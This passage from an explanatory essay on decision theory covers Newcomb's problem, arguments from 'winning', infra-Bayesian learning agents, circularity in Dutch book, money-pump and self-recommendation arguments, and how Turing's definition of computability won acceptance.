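|---|---|---|---|
| Heads | Up | 40 | 400 |
| Heads | Down | 0 | 0 |
| Tails | Up | 40 | 28 |
| Tails | Down | 0 | 44 |

If the coin lands heads, Up pays at least 40 and Down pays nothing. Every plausible theory recommends Up, and the Demon knows it.

If the coin lands tails, the payoff depends on what the Demon expected Chooser to do in that case. If it expected Up, hearing "Up" gives it no information and hearing "Down" surprises it, so it guesses at random either way. Up is then worth (40 + 28) ÷ 2 = 34 on average, and Down is worth (0 + 44) ÷ 2 = 22. If it expected Down, it takes "Up" to mean heads and "Down" to mean tails, so Up is worth 40 and Down is worth 44.

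| After tails | Demon expected Up | Demon expected Down | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up | 34 | 40 | 74 |
| Down | 22 | 44 | 66 |

Under EDT, Chooser assumes that the Demon has predicted correctly, compares 34 with 44, and announces Down. An EDT follower therefore gets 40 after heads and 44 after tails, an average of 42.

Causal decision theorists disagree about this case. They agree about Newcomb's problem because taking both boxes is better whatever the prediction, but here each act is better if the Demon predicted it. Some side with EDT, some permit either act, and on Joyce's view the answer depends on how likely Chooser initially thinks each act is. Gallow's theory recommends Up, based on the sums in the last column. A follower of Gallow always announces Up, the Demon always guesses at random, and the average payoff is (40 + 400 + 40 + 28) ÷ 4 = 127.

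Ahmed and Price's reasoning therefore implies that it is rational to reject EDT, because everyone can see that Gallow's followers do better. But they do better by luck. If we replace the 400 with x, Gallow's followers average (108 + x) ÷ 4, which is less than the EDT followers' average of 42 whenever x is below 60. Yet x is a payoff for heads, where the theories agree. They disagree only about tails, where neither theory takes x into account.

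Ian Wells had already described a game in which EDT's followers do worse than CDT's. Ahmed objected that the two groups were not in the same position, because each knew which theory they would use later. Weatherson answers that this is also true of Newcomb's problem, where a two-boxer expects box B to be empty and a one-boxer expects it to be full. If the objection is good, it also defeats the argument from riches in Newcomb's problem, where that argument was first made. Weatherson adds that the objection doesn't apply to his own game, since everyone has the same beliefs once the coin lands tails. That is doubtful, because a Chooser who knows their own theory will also have a view about what the Demon expected, but his first answer is enough to meet the objection.

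Weatherson concludes that EDT's supporters cannot consistently use the argument from riches. He does not offer the game as an argument against EDT or for Gallow's theory, which still earns less in Newcomb's problem. He suspects that supporters of any theory on which agents choose by what can still happen face the same problem. The game does not raise this problem for theories that assess a whole policy in advance. An agent who chose a policy before the coin landed would always announce Up when x is 400 and would announce Down after tails when x is below 60, getting the higher average in both cases. Objections to these theories have to come from elsewhere, such as cases like Bomb, in which a usually reliable predictor has made a known mistake.

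### Changing the act or changing the theory

Greene compares decision theorists to pharmacologists. A pharmacologist varies a treatment, controls for everything the treatment does not affect, and records the outcome. A thought experiment about Newcomb's problem can vary either the act or the decision theory. If only the act varies, the contents of box B stay fixed, and taking both boxes yields $1,000 more than taking one. If the theory varies and the experiment begins before the prediction, people whose theory recommends taking one box tend to get $1,000,000, while the others tend to get $1,000. Greene attributes the whole dispute to the choice of which to vary.

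A success-first theory is one that people adopt because its followers get the best average results, assuming they have accurate beliefs and unlimited time to think. The case for it is that false beliefs, limited abilities and bad luck can all keep people from their goals, and it would be odd if rationality were a further obstacle. The approach also handles the smoking lesion case without appealing to intuition. Neither smoking nor any theory that recommends it affects who has the lesion, so people who refrain lose the pleasure of smoking and gain nothing.

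Greene takes inspiration from the economist Thomas Schelling, who asked people to name heads or tails and offered a prize if a partner in another room named the same side. Standard game theory gives no reason to prefer either side, and players who pick at random win half the time. In experiments, a large majority pick heads. If 80% do, two strangers match 68% of the time (0.8² + 0.2²). Schelling held that whatever rule does best here is a rational rule, even if nobody can derive it from axioms. His argument is persuasive because both players want the prize and no one disputes what counts as winning.

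In Newcomb's problem, the success-first approach has consequences that many one-boxers will not like. When both boxes are transparent, followers of EDT take both, as followers of CDT do, and usually find box B empty. Someone who defends one-boxing in the original problem because one-boxers end up richer should therefore also leave the visible $1,000 behind in this version. The date of the prediction also matters, because if the predictor acted before the agent was born, no theory the agent adopts can affect what the predictor did. Greene says an experiment on such a case would test whatever produced the agent, not the agent's own rationality.

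Older success-first theories also have trouble with the timing of the prediction. Edward McClennen's "resolute chooser" sticks to earlier plans, but in the usual story the agent doesn't hear about the prediction in advance and so has no plan to stick to. Christopher Meacham's agent follows the strategy that their initial credences, before any evidence, would have favoured. Whether that strategy is to take one box depends on how probable those credences make it that the prediction is still to come, and that probability seems impossible to specify. Greene finds none of these theories entirely satisfactory but thinks FDT might solve the problem, because its recommendation does not depend on when the prediction is made.

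### Imposing a theory on a population

In June 2026 the idea of varying the theory received an exact definition. Sjölander (2026), in *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory*, takes the position of a policymaker who could make a whole population follow one theory, for example through education. The measure is:

score of theory d = average utility if everyone's decision theory were set to d

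This differs from the average utility of the people who already follow d, who may be unusual in other ways.

For Newcomb's problem, let x be the small sum, z the large one, and q(d) the probability that the predictor expects two-boxing when everyone follows d. If everyone followed CDT, they would all take both boxes. If everyone followed EDT, and the predictor were accurate enough, they would all take one. The scores are then:

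CDT: x + z × (1 − q(CDT))

EDT: z × (1 − q(EDT))

CDT therefore scores higher exactly when

q(CDT) − q(EDT) < x ÷ z

The left-hand side measures how much the theory affects the prediction. With the usual prizes, x ÷ z is 0.001, so EDT wins if switching everyone from EDT to CDT would raise the chance of a two-box prediction by more than a tenth of a percentage point. A predictor who reads people's eye movements or brain activity might well detect the change. If she is right 99% of the time under either theory, EDT scores $990,000 and CDT scores $11,000. But if she uses only age, sex and education, the theory has no effect on her prediction, and CDT wins by $1,000.

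The two averages can diverge widely, as they do in Neal's example of a predictor who sorts people into groups by something like a gene. One-boxers in that population average over three times as much as two-boxers. But if everybody took one box, box B would still be full only 31% of the time, so the average would be about $311,000, compared with about $312,000 if everybody took both. Comparing existing one-boxers with existing two-boxers would therefore rank the policies in the wrong order.

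Sjölander also shows that a theory that has people choose at random can beat both. Suppose each box can hold $1,000, and the probability that the predictor expects two-boxing is p², where p is the probability that people's theory has them take both boxes. If p is 0 or 1, average winnings are $1,000. If p is one half, they are $500 + (0.75 × $1,000), or $1,250.

The measure determines what a policymaker who wants to raise average wealth should teach. It also explains why people who picture different predictors disagree about Newcomb's problem. But a causal decision theorist can accept all these numbers without giving up the theory. If the theory people hold affects the predictions, it may be wise to teach them to take one box, just as a causal decision theorist would sign a promise to do so before the prediction. Someone already standing in front of the boxes, though, can't change what the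 predictor saw. Sjölander says the right measure depends on one's perspective, and does not expect everyone to accept this one.

The score also depends on how the competing theories are defined. Sjölander proposes a "personal decision theory", under which agents maximize their own utility, and proves that it is optimal if agents' beliefs are correct and the theory affects utility only through agents' acts. Suppose smoking is good for 60% of people and bad for the rest. Under Sjölander's version of CDT, everyone does what is best on average, so everyone smokes and 60% do well. Under personal decision theory, people know which group they are in and choose accordingly, so everyone does well. Many causal decision theorists would say that their theory already lets people use what they know about themselves.

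### What "winning" leaves open

In *Winning isn't enough*, Clifton and DiGiovanni (2024) doubt that any idea of good performance is enough by itself for choosing a decision theory. They consider several things people might mean by "good performance".

One demand is that an agent never choose a course of action that is certain to turn out worse than another. This is reasonable but excludes little. Agents who meet it behave as if they had a prior and a utility function, but these could be almost any prior and utility function, and the agents need not consciously calculate with either.

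Another standard is to approach the best possible results in the long run, as a logical inductor or a good learning algorithm does. Such guarantees assume that agents can see their results and keep trying. People who want to improve the distant future cannot see the results they care about, and they cannot try again after an irreversible mistake.

People also recommend rules that have worked before, but a rule like "go with your gut" may work for judging character and fail for picking stocks. To tell which of these a new problem resembles, we need beliefs about why the rule worked. Past success can justify those beliefs only if we already assume that the future will resemble the past.

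Finally, a theory might count as "winning" because it recommends what already seemed right. Its success would then depend on the same intuitive verdicts that counting winnings was supposed to replace. Clifton and DiGiovanni conclude that people also need principles such as Occam's razor, which they accept because they find them compelling rather than because following them increases winnings.

In the comments on *Winning isn't enough*, one reader described a widespread feeling that one-boxing is objectively better because one-boxers "simply win". Another doubted that anyone thinks avoiding certain losses is a complete guide to action. The first reader also argued that any exact definition of winning already requires a decision theory. Sjölander's measure partly supports this. It is exact and treats all theories alike, but someone must first choose to measure the effect of imposing a theory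 instead of the effect of an act.

### Agents that learn

Researchers can also build agents, let them play, and add up the rewards. In reinforcement learning, a program tries actions, receives rewards, and adjusts its policy, which gives the probability of each action. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) traces this work to a 2021 paper by James Bell and colleagues on environments that respond to the agent's policy. Bell and colleagues proved that agents that learn the value of each action can settle only on "ratifiable" policies (roughly, those that still look best once the agent is following them). Such agents may also fail to settle on the best policy.

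In Newcomb's problem, an agent that learns from its winnings can end up earning less than it could have. Suppose the transparent box holds 1 and the opaque box holds 10 or nothing. The agent takes only the opaque box with probability p, and a predictor that knows this policy fills the opaque box with probability p. Taking only the opaque box then earns 10p on average, and taking both earns 10p + 1. Since taking both earns 1 more whatever the current policy, the agent shifts towards it. As it does, the opaque box is full less often, until the agent earns 1 a round, whereas an agent that always took only the opaque box would earn 10.

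Aryal and colleagues built a different kind of agent, based on a framework called infra-Bayesianism that Kosoy helped to develop. A Bayesian agent gives every hypothesis a probability, but an infra-Bayesian agent can leave some without one. It chooses the policy whose expected reward is highest in the worst case. When the researchers gave every hypothesis a probability, the agent behaved exactly like a Bayesian one in four simple test environments.

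They ran Newcomb's problem with the payoffs above and a predictor of accuracy α, who fills the opaque box with probability p(2α − 1) + (1 − α). The average reward is therefore:

10 × (p(2α − 1) + 1 − α) + (1 − p)

The agent's expected payoff rises with p, its probability of taking one box, if the predictor's accuracy α is above 0.55, and falls if α is below it. Over 1,000 episodes at each accuracy, the agent took one box above 0.55 and both boxes below it, and earned the best possible average payoff. But it had learned nothing, because the researchers had given it the payoffs and the predictor's accuracy. It evaluated each policy on the assumption that the prediction would change with the policy, which is enough to give one-boxing the higher expected payoff when α is above 0.55. An agent that assumed the prediction was fixed would have taken both boxes.

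Aryal and colleagues say that their agent chooses correctly "for the correct reason", and that EDT also recommends one box but misrepresents the causal structure. They may be right about the reasons, but the winnings are no evidence for this, because EDT's threshold with these payoffs is also 0.55 and its followers would earn the same rewards.

Two other experiments used slot machines with two arms. In one, the chance of a reward of 1 could change at every step, between 0.3 and 0.7 for the first arm and between 0.4 and 0.8 for the second. The infra-Bayesian agent always pulled the second arm, which guaranteed an average reward of at least 0.4. Each Bayesian agent used for comparison was certain of one extreme combination of probabilities, and some of those priors favoured the first arm, where the average reward could be as low as 0.3. Aryal and colleagues acknowledge that a Bayesian with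 a uniform prior over the allowed range would also have pulled the second arm.

The other experiment involved real learning. One arm paid 1 with probability 0.7 and the other with probability 0.3, and the agent had to discover which was which. In "risky" worlds, the better arm also had some chance of costing 1,000. Regret is how much less an agent can expect to earn than the best policy would for someone who knew the world. The Bayesian agents in the table always chose the arm that currently looked best:

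| Share of worlds that are risky | Agent | Runs with a catastrophe | Median regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | 4% | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian, expects 99% | 4% | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian, expects 1% | 65% | 609.6 |
| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | 0% | 39.6 |
| 1% | Bayesian, expects 1% | 1.5% | 0.4 |

The infra-Bayesian agent did far better than a Bayesian with a badly wrong prior and no better than one with the right prior in risky worlds, and its median regret was about a hundred times higher when nearly all worlds were safe. Which agent looks best overall depends on how often each kind of world occurs, how wrong the Bayesian's prior is, and whether one cares about the median or the worst case. Aryal and colleagues had to choose all of these before running the agents. They did not report results for a Bayesian with a moderate prior, such as 50%.

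The definition of regret can decide which agent does better. In one version of Newcomb's problem with a perfect predictor, a two-boxer earns 1 and a one-boxer earns 10. Compared with the best policy, the two-boxer has a regret of 9 and the one-boxer has none. A causal decision theorist would instead compare each act with the best act given what was already in the box. The one-boxer then has a regret of 1, because taking both boxes would have earned 11, and the two-boxer has none.

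## Where does the method argue in a circle?

In that version of Newcomb's problem, one-boxers and two-boxers can each define regret so that their own choice involves none. A theory helps confirm itself when it supplies the standard used to judge it. This can also happen when the theory influences how people describe a case or who judges the case, or when its followers use the theory to decide whether to keep it.

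Such circles are sometimes harmless, and one way to check is to ask whether the procedure could have rejected the theory. A student who marks their exam using their own answers as the key gets full marks whatever they wrote, so the marks are no evidence that the answers are right.

### Describing the case

The smoking lesion counts against EDT only on some descriptions. Suppose that in a population of 100, everyone with the lesion feels a distinctive craving and nobody else does:

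| | Smoke | Don't smoke | Have the lesion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feel the craving | 40 | 10 | all |
| Don't feel it | 10 | 40 | none |

An agent who knows only the totals sees that 80% of smokers have the lesion, compared with 20% of non-smokers. With the earlier payoffs and cancer rates, smoking has an expected value of 207,000 under EDT and refraining has 794,000, so the agent refrains. But an agent who notices the craving already knows they have the lesion. Smoking is then worth 11,000 and refraining 10,000, while for an agent who notices no craving the values are 991,000 and 990,000. Smoking is better by 1,000 in both cases, so EDT gives the intuitive answer, which is to smoke.

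This is a numerical version of the tickle defence. The philosopher Ellery Eells argued more generally that if agents know themselves well enough, EDT will rarely lead them to manage the news. But whoever writes the case decides what the agent notices, so a critic can make EDT fail by leaving out the craving, and a supporter can make it pass by adding it.

The table also can't describe a population that follows EDT. Nobody in that population would smoke, unless they all knew whether they had the craving, in which case everybody would. The critic must therefore explain why a follower of EDT should treat the people in the table as a guide to their own health.

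Some cases even need a rule about who may play. When both of Newcomb's boxes are transparent, a person might resolve to take both if box B is full and only box B if it is empty. No prediction about this person could come true. *Binding and Its Consequences* (Meacham 2010) discusses a version that excludes such people.

Theorists disagree about whether a decision theory can be faulted for its advice in situations its followers could never be in. If it can't, some theories become very hard to refute, so critics of functional decision theory (FDT) use cases like Bomb, where the predictor makes rare mistakes and an FDT follower could therefore face the situation.

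Supporters of the tickle defence can make it testable too, by accepting a general rule in advance, such as that agents always know their own desires. They then can't add a craving only where EDT needs one. Soares and Fallenstein looked for a case that would defeat EDT even under such a rule, and devised an early version of XOR Blackmail. Even if the agent in this case knows its desires perfectly, EDT still implies paying $100 million to someone whose message has no effect on the bad news, so most people would say the defence fails.

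### Choosing the standard

Some arguments for the laws of probability rely on the threat of losing money instead of intuitions about cases. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* gives the example of someone who has a credence of 0.51 in a claim and 0.51 in its negation. They will pay 51 cents for a bet that returns $1 if the claim is true, and 51 cents for one that returns $1 if it is false. If they buy both, they spend $1.02 and are certain to get back exactly $1.

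Nobody disputes the arithmetic, but Hájek shows in *Dutch Book Arguments* that the argument needs further premises. One is the package principle, that several bets together are worth the sum of their separate values. This can fail when, for example, two bets each pay too little for a bus ticket, and so are of little use alone, but together pay enough.

The argument comes closest to a circle when it assumes that a person will pay the sum of the two prices for the pair of bets. Whether values of this kind must add up is very nearly the question at issue. Someone with the credences above might notice that the pair always returns $1 and refuse to pay more than $1 for it, and a bookie could not then exploit them. Measuring the bets in utility doesn't solve the problem. Hájek points out that the usual definition of utility depends on a theorem about preferences that already supports the laws of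 probability, so the Dutch book may become unnecessary.

Defenders can reply that the bookie only illustrates an inconsistency. A person who would pay $1.02 for two bets, but only $1 for the certain dollar they add up to, puts two values on the same thing. *Dutch Books, Additivity, and Utility Theory*, a partial defence of Dutch book arguments, concludes that they have more value than most critics think. This reply avoids the objection that one could refuse to bet, but it still needs the package principle, because the person has two values for the pair only if they add the prices of the separate bets.

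Showing that someone is exploitable does not yet show that they are irrational. A certain loss of a penny is better than a 99.9% chance of losing a million dollars. The person with credences of 0.51 in both a claim and its negation could also make a certain profit, by selling both bets for a total of $1.02 and paying out $1. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, Hájek answers this second problem by assuming that people also accept bets that are better than fair. Someone with credences of 0.5 and 0.5 will then buy both bets at 49 cents each and make a certain profit too. Certain profits are therefore open to everyone, but only people who break the laws of probability face certain losses from a finite set of such bets. Hájek notes that people who break these laws will all die, but so will people who obey them, so the argument would have no force without a proof that obeying the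 laws prevents such losses.

Money pumps raise similar questions. Suppose someone owns A and prefers B to A, C to B, and A to C. A trader plans to offer them B for A, then C for B, then A for C, each time for a small fee. If the owner looks ahead, they know that once they have C they will pay to return to A. Accepting the second offer would therefore leave them with A after more fees. They prefer B, so they refuse, and the pump stops. *Money Pump with Foresight* describes another pump that works even on someone who looks ahead, if the trader persists, but it also questions whether being exploitable proves someone irrational.

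These arguments also rely on Decision-Tree Separability, the premise that the rational choice now depends only on what can still happen. *Money pump arguments assume memoryless agents* questions this premise, since a person could avoid the pump by making a plan and sticking to it. Followers of FDT also reject it. They think the hitchhiker should pay the driver because a hitchhiker who wouldn't pay would have been left to die in the desert, even though that can no longer happen. So a money pump argument that assumes separability is not a neutral argument against FDT.

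Johan Gustafsson replies in *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022) that sticking to plans, once spelled out in detail, has problems of its own. In *Money pumps for agents who are ambiguity-averse or ambiguity-seeking*, Elga and Gustafsson (2026) try to use weaker premises. They argue that people who prefer known odds to unknown ones, or the reverse, will give up something they could have kept and gain nothing in return. Their argument doesn't assume that rational agents expect to choose rationally after an irrational choice. Dropping that assumption leaves less room for hidden circularity, but the argument still counts being open to exploitation as a fault.

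Philosophers have also applied the standard to expected utility theory. In a case by Frank Arntzenius, Adam Elga and John Hawthorne, Satan offers Eve infinitely many slices of an apple within two minutes, each half the size of the last. The whole apple is worth 1 unit of utility to her, but accepting infinitely many slices reduces her utility by 10. Each slice makes her better off whatever she does about the others, so CDT and EDT both imply that she should take every one, and she ends up with −9. Arntzenius and colleagues concluded that the theory was sound and that Eve's problem was just that she couldn't bind herself to a plan.

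Meacham rejects this excuse. If theorists accept it for Eve, they should also consider it for people with circular preferences, who could escape the money pump by binding themselves. If theorists overrule the test whenever their own theory fails it, the test cannot count against that theory. Gustafsson's book avoids the double standard by arguing that people who follow expected utility theory and use foresight escape exploitation even in infinite series.

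### Choosing the cases and the judges

Most toy problems come from people who already favour a theory. Soares and Fallenstein devised separate blackmail cases to expose flaws in EDT, CDT and the rule that followers of CDT would adopt in its place. Looking for a theory's weak points is reasonable, but the choice of cases affects the score. If two theories disagree about 20 cases and each is right about 10, an advocate of either theory can publish only five cases, all of which that theory gets right and its rival gets wrong.

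The judges aren't a random sample either. In a hypothetical group of 100 students, half would take two boxes in Newcomb's problem and half would take one. If 30% of the two-boxers become decision theorists because they find causal reasoning natural, but only 10% of the one-boxers enter the field, it gains 15 two-boxers and 5 one-boxers. Two-boxers then make up 75% of the new specialists, although no argument has changed anyone's mind. In the 2020 survey, the actual figure for specialists was 73%. Selection of this kind would produce such a majority whether or not taking two boxes is right, though the survey doesn't show that it did.

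Training can affect how specialists judge a case. Savage's first answer to Allais's problem was a possible counterexample to his own theory, and he used that theory to revise the answer.

Still, trained judges sometimes turn against their own theory, as Egan did because of cases like the Psychopath Button. Such verdicts deserve more weight than verdicts that agree with the judge's theory, because training and selection would tend to produce agreement.

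### Would a follower keep the theory?

Pettigrew (2023), in *On choosing how to choose*, tries to avoid relying on either intuitions or money pumps. He objects that a money pump shows a theory doing badly in one situation, when the theory might do well enough elsewhere to make up for it.

His example is Maximin, the rule of choosing the option with the best worst outcome. Suppose someone chooses first between a certain 1 and a bet that pays 3 if it rains, then between a certain 1 and a bet that pays 3 if it doesn't. Under Maximin, they take the certain 1 both times and get 2, although the two bets together would have paid 3 in any weather. But if both bets had depended on rain, they would have paid either 6 or nothing. A cautious person who doesn't know which pair of bets they will be offered might well prefer a guaranteed 2.

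Weighing one situation against another requires a decision theory, so Pettigrew applies each theory to the choice of a decision theory. A theory is self-recommending if it permits its followers to choose it, and self-undermining if it does not.

Expected utility theory passes, at least when the choice of theory doesn't affect the state of the world. In every problem its followers might face, it selects an option with the highest expected utility by their own credences, so no rival can have a higher average. Lara Buchak's risk-weighted theory, which permits Allais's choices, often fails. In one version, a cautious agent squares the probability of doing better than the worst outcome. An even chance of 3 or nothing is then worth 0.5² × 3 = 0.75, so the agent prefers 1 for certain. Pettigrew calculated how this agent would rate various rules for dealing with an unknown future choice. Less cautious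 rules, with exponents between about 1.2 and 2, scored higher than the agent's own.

Bad theories can also pass the test of recommending themselves. One example is the theory that every option is permissible. Maximin is another, because the worst case is the same under every theory, namely a choice between options that both yield nothing. Lewis's *Immodest Inductive Methods* describes a similar case, in which a fortune-teller looks into her crystal ball to check whether it is reliable and sees the answer "Yes".

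Lewis also gives a less obvious example. Consider a family of methods for predicting the colour of the next ball from a bag, where the only possible colours are red and blue. Each method adds λ imaginary balls, half of each colour, to the real sample:

credence in red = (red balls drawn + λ/2) ÷ (balls drawn + λ)

After one red ball, the credence that the next ball is red is 2/3 if λ is 2, and 1 if λ is 0. Lewis proves that, by a standard measure of accuracy, exactly one value of λ has the highest expected accuracy according to the credences it produces. If every ball so far has been the same colour, that value is 0, so the only method that passes the test makes people certain of the next colour after a single draw. Lewis considers this plainly unreasonable and suggests reconsidering the assumptions, such as the measure of accuracy, using an intuition about a case to overrule the result of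 the test.

A theory's failure by its own standards seems more serious. Lewis says that readers couldn't completely trust a consumer magazine that ranked a rival above itself. Pettigrew argues that it could never be irrational to use a theory that correctly identifies the rational options, so a self-undermining theory can't be correct.

CDT appears to fail in this way. Suppose an agent who follows CDT can change their decision theory at noon, and a predictor who is right 99% of the time will examine them at one o'clock. Becoming a one-boxer then has an expected value of $990,000, compared with $11,000 for remaining a two-boxer. If the predictor instead examined them at eleven, becoming a one-boxer cannot change what is in box B and loses them $1,000. CDT therefore recommends switching to a theory that takes one box if the prediction is made after noon and both boxes otherwise.

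Soares and Fallenstein find the same pattern with copies. CDT recommends that an agent who expects to be copied first become a cooperator, since both copies will then cooperate. After the copying, CDT recommends against becoming one, even though the agent still wants the same things, because each copy treats the other's decision as fixed.

They also object to the successor. In a case called Retro Blackmail, a researcher has obtained an agent's original program and uses it to predict whether the agent would pay $100 million to stop a virus that would cost it $150 million. The agent can then change itself so that it would refuse. Under CDT, the change cannot affect how the old program behaves, so the agent leaves itself open to blackmail. In one model of the case, it would even pay $49 million to avoid the change.

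Yudkowsky and Soares argue that a theory that advises its followers to abandon it is not a strong candidate for the correct one. They say it would be strange to have to hide decision theory textbooks from people we love in case they adopt the correct theory and do worse. A causal decision theorist can answer that adopting a theory is an act with its own effects. For example, if an eccentric paid people a million dollars to give up a theory, almost any theory would recommend taking the money. Pettigrew's proof for expected utility theory sets aside the effects of adopting a theory, and he leaves open how causal and evidential decision theory do on his test.

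Whether Newcomb's predictor is like the eccentric depends on how the earlier dispute about fair problems is resolved. The case of the copies is harder to dismiss because nobody rewards or punishes anyone for holding a theory, and the loss comes entirely from what two followers of CDT do. But a causal decision theorist can still say that each copy chooses correctly, and that the earlier change is valuable only because it also changes the other player.

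The timing of the prediction also affects the result. *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?* (2024) considers a predictor who relies on the agent's DNA at birth. From every later point in the agent's life, CDT recommends taking both boxes. A follower of CDT therefore never has a reason to switch to another theory, so CDT recommends itself in this case. Its followers still usually leave with $1,000.

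EDT also has failures. Meacham describes another case by Arntzenius, in which the Yankees have a 90% chance of winning each of ten baseball games. A bet on the Yankees wins $1 or loses $2, while a bet on the Red Sox wins $2 or loses $1. Before each bet, a perfect predictor tells the agent whether they will win it. The Red Sox bet wins more if the answer is "win" and loses less if it is "lose", so a follower of EDT always bets on the Red Sox and loses $7 on average. Before hearing any predictions, the same person would rather commit to betting on the Yankees and gain $7 on average.

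Failing a test of self-recommendation can be stronger evidence than passing it. Suppose every correct theory recommends itself and so do 90% of incorrect ones. Passing then multiplies the odds that a theory is correct by only 1 ÷ 0.9, or about 1.1, while failing rules the theory out. But if 10% of correct theories also fail, because following them has unwelcome side effects, failing is no evidence against a theory. The case against CDT therefore depends on how often following a correct theory would have such effects, and one-boxers and two-boxers are unlikely to agree about that.

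### Which circles are harmless?

Goodman's mutual adjustment of rules and inferences is circular, but unlike the student's answer key, it could reject either one.

Philosophers have debated a similar circle in defences of induction, the practice of expecting past patterns to continue. In the 1950s Max Black argued that induction can support itself, since it has usually worked and so will probably work next time. This argument is rule-circular, meaning that it uses the rule it defends without assuming the conclusion as a premise. Wesley Salmon objected that the opposite rule, expecting past patterns to reverse, can support itself too, since it has usually failed and so, by its own standard, will probably succeed next time.

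A procedure should be more likely to reject a theory if the theory is wrong than if it is right. Induction meets this criterion, since we would expect a bad record if it were unreliable. The opposite rule fails because its followers would reject it only after it had worked. The crystal ball fails because nothing links its answer to its accuracy. Asking only whether the procedure could have rejected the theory doesn't settle this dispute, because the answer is yes in all three cases. A bad record would have counted against induction, a good record would have counted against the opposite rule, and the crystal ball could have shown "No".

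An eye test is circular, since people use their eyes to check their eyes, but it is harmless because the letters still look blurred to someone with poor sight. We can tell that their sight is at fault partly because anyone can walk up to the chart and see what the letters are. For coherent credences, the nearest equivalent to walking up to the chart is a proof about which bets lead to certain losses, although someone must first accept the package principle. In Newcomb's problem, we can open the boxes and count the money, but for a two-boxer, the amount doesn't settle which choice was rational.

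## Which concepts found by reflection have lasted, and is agency like them?

Some concepts that people worked out mainly by reflection have since gained much independent support, which rational choice has not. Computability is the best example, and researchers in agent foundations often take it as a model for their own work.

### How Turing convinced Gödel

In 1928 the mathematicians David Hilbert and Wilhelm Ackermann asked for "a determinate, finite procedure" for deciding whether a formula of logic is valid, meaning true under every interpretation (translation from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to The Church-Turing Thesis*). Anyone who found such a procedure could show it to people without defining "procedure" exactly, but proving that there isn't one requires an exact definition.

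Mathematicians already had reason to distrust a definition that merely fitted the examples. The primitive recursive functions are, roughly, those a computer can calculate with loops whose number of rounds it knows before starting. They include addition, multiplication, powers and nearly every other function that mathematicians use in arithmetic. But suppose we list all the primitive recursive functions of one number as f₁, f₂, f₃ and so on, and define

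g(n) = fₙ(n) + 1

We can calculate g(n) by looking up the nth function on the list, so g is computable. But g isn't on the list, because it differs from the nth function at n. So the definition is too narrow, even though it fits the familiar cases.

In the early 1930s the logician Alonzo Church worked with a wider class, the functions definable in the lambda calculus. In this notation even numbers are functions, so the number 3 is the operation of applying a function three times. Church's student Stephen Kleene found definitions for one computable function after another, though subtracting 1 was so difficult that Church had almost decided it couldn't be done. In 1934 Church suggested to Kurt Gödel that the lambda-definable functions were exactly the computable ones. Gödel called the proposal "thoroughly unsatisfactory" and suggested writing down axioms for the accepted properties of computation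 and seeing what followed from them.

Gödel soon gave his own definition, general recursiveness, in which one derives a function's values from a set of equations. Church and Kleene proved that the two definitions cover the same functions. When Church published his proposal in 1936, he stated it in terms of recursiveness, probably in response to Gödel's doubts, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Alonzo Church*. But Gödel had not been sure that his own definition covered every computation either, and the proof did not settle this, because both definitions could have left out the same computations.

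Alan Turing started instead from a person calculating with a pencil on squared paper. Such a person can tell apart only finitely many symbols, because if there were infinitely many, some would look almost identical. The person can take in only a few squares at a glance and has only finitely many relevant states of mind. Each step changes one symbol or moves the person's attention a short way, and the next step depends only on the symbols in view and the state of mind. A finite table can therefore describe everything the person does, and a machine can follow the table. For example, this table adds 1 to a binary number, starting from the right-hand digit:

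| Symbol | Write | Then |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | move one square left and repeat |
| 0 or blank | 1 | stop |

It turns 1011 (eleven) into 1100 (twelve).

This persuaded Gödel, who later wrote that the correctness of the definition "was established beyond any doubt by Turing" (quoted in New World Encyclopedia's *Alonzo Church*). Church had asked people to accept a definition because it fitted every known example, whereas Turing asked them to accept a few limits on what someone with a pencil can do and argued from those limits to the definition. In DiGiovanni's terms, Church relied mostly on verdicts and Turing on reasons.

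Turing's definition also turned out to be equivalent to Church's, which Turing described as "very differently defined" in a passage quoted in *Mathematical works of Vladimir A. Uspensky* (2020). Emil Post independently described nearly the same machine. *The Incomputable Alan Turing* (2012) accepts these equivalences as plenty of evidence for the definition, but finds Turing's original argument more persuasive.

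The argument that ruled out the primitive recursive functions does not work against Turing machines. We can list all Turing machines and try to define g(n) as one more than the nth machine's output for n. But some machines never stop, and Turing's work implies that no machine can always determine which ones, so g is not computable. In 1946 Gödel called this "a kind of miracle", and added that computability, unusually, did not depend on the choice of formalism. By contrast, the Solomonoff prior varies with the choice of universal Turing machine.

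Turing's definition also had consequences that nobody had required of it. A universal machine can do the work of any other machine when given that machine's table, which is the principle behind general-purpose computers. And no machine can carry out the procedure that Hilbert and Ackermann wanted.

### Squeezing a concept between two definitions

In 1967 the logician Georg Kreisel showed how one can sometimes prove that an exact definition matches an informal concept. Kreisel's example was validity in the logic of Hilbert and Ackermann's problem. It takes three claims:

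1. If a formula has a proof by the standard rules, it is valid, because each rule plainly preserves truth.
2. If a formula is valid, it is true under every interpretation that set theory can describe, because those are some of the possible interpretations.
3. If a formula is true under every interpretation that set theory can describe, it has a proof by the standard rules.

The third claim is a theorem that Gödel had proved by 1930. By these claims, every provable formula is valid, every valid formula is true in all set-theoretic interpretations, and every formula true in all those interpretations is provable, so the three notions cover the same formulas. Philosophers call this a squeezing argument. Only the first two claims rest on intuition. Each is a one-way implication that is hard to doubt, and nobody has to judge a borderline case.

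The philosopher Peter Smith has since applied the method to computability. The lower limit is what Turing machines can compute. The upper limit is what a more flexible kind of machine can compute by rearranging a network of symbols instead of writing on a tape, and the two limits coincide.

For rational choice, the sufficient and necessary conditions do not coincide. An act that EDT, CDT and FDT all rank first is presumably rational, and an act that all three rank below some other act presumably isn't. But each choice in Newcomb's problem comes first under at least one theory and second under another. No theorem settles such cases, so someone has to judge them, which a squeezing argument would make unnecessary.

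### Shannon's requirements

Claude Shannon, whose account of chess Soares and Fallenstein admired, derived another lasting concept from three requirements. In 1948 he wanted a measure, H, of how uncertain we are about which of several outcomes will occur. First, small changes in the probabilities should change H only slightly. Second, if all outcomes are equally likely, H should be larger when there are more of them. Third, if we learn the outcome in two stages, H should equal the uncertainty of the first stage plus the average uncertainty that remains for the second.

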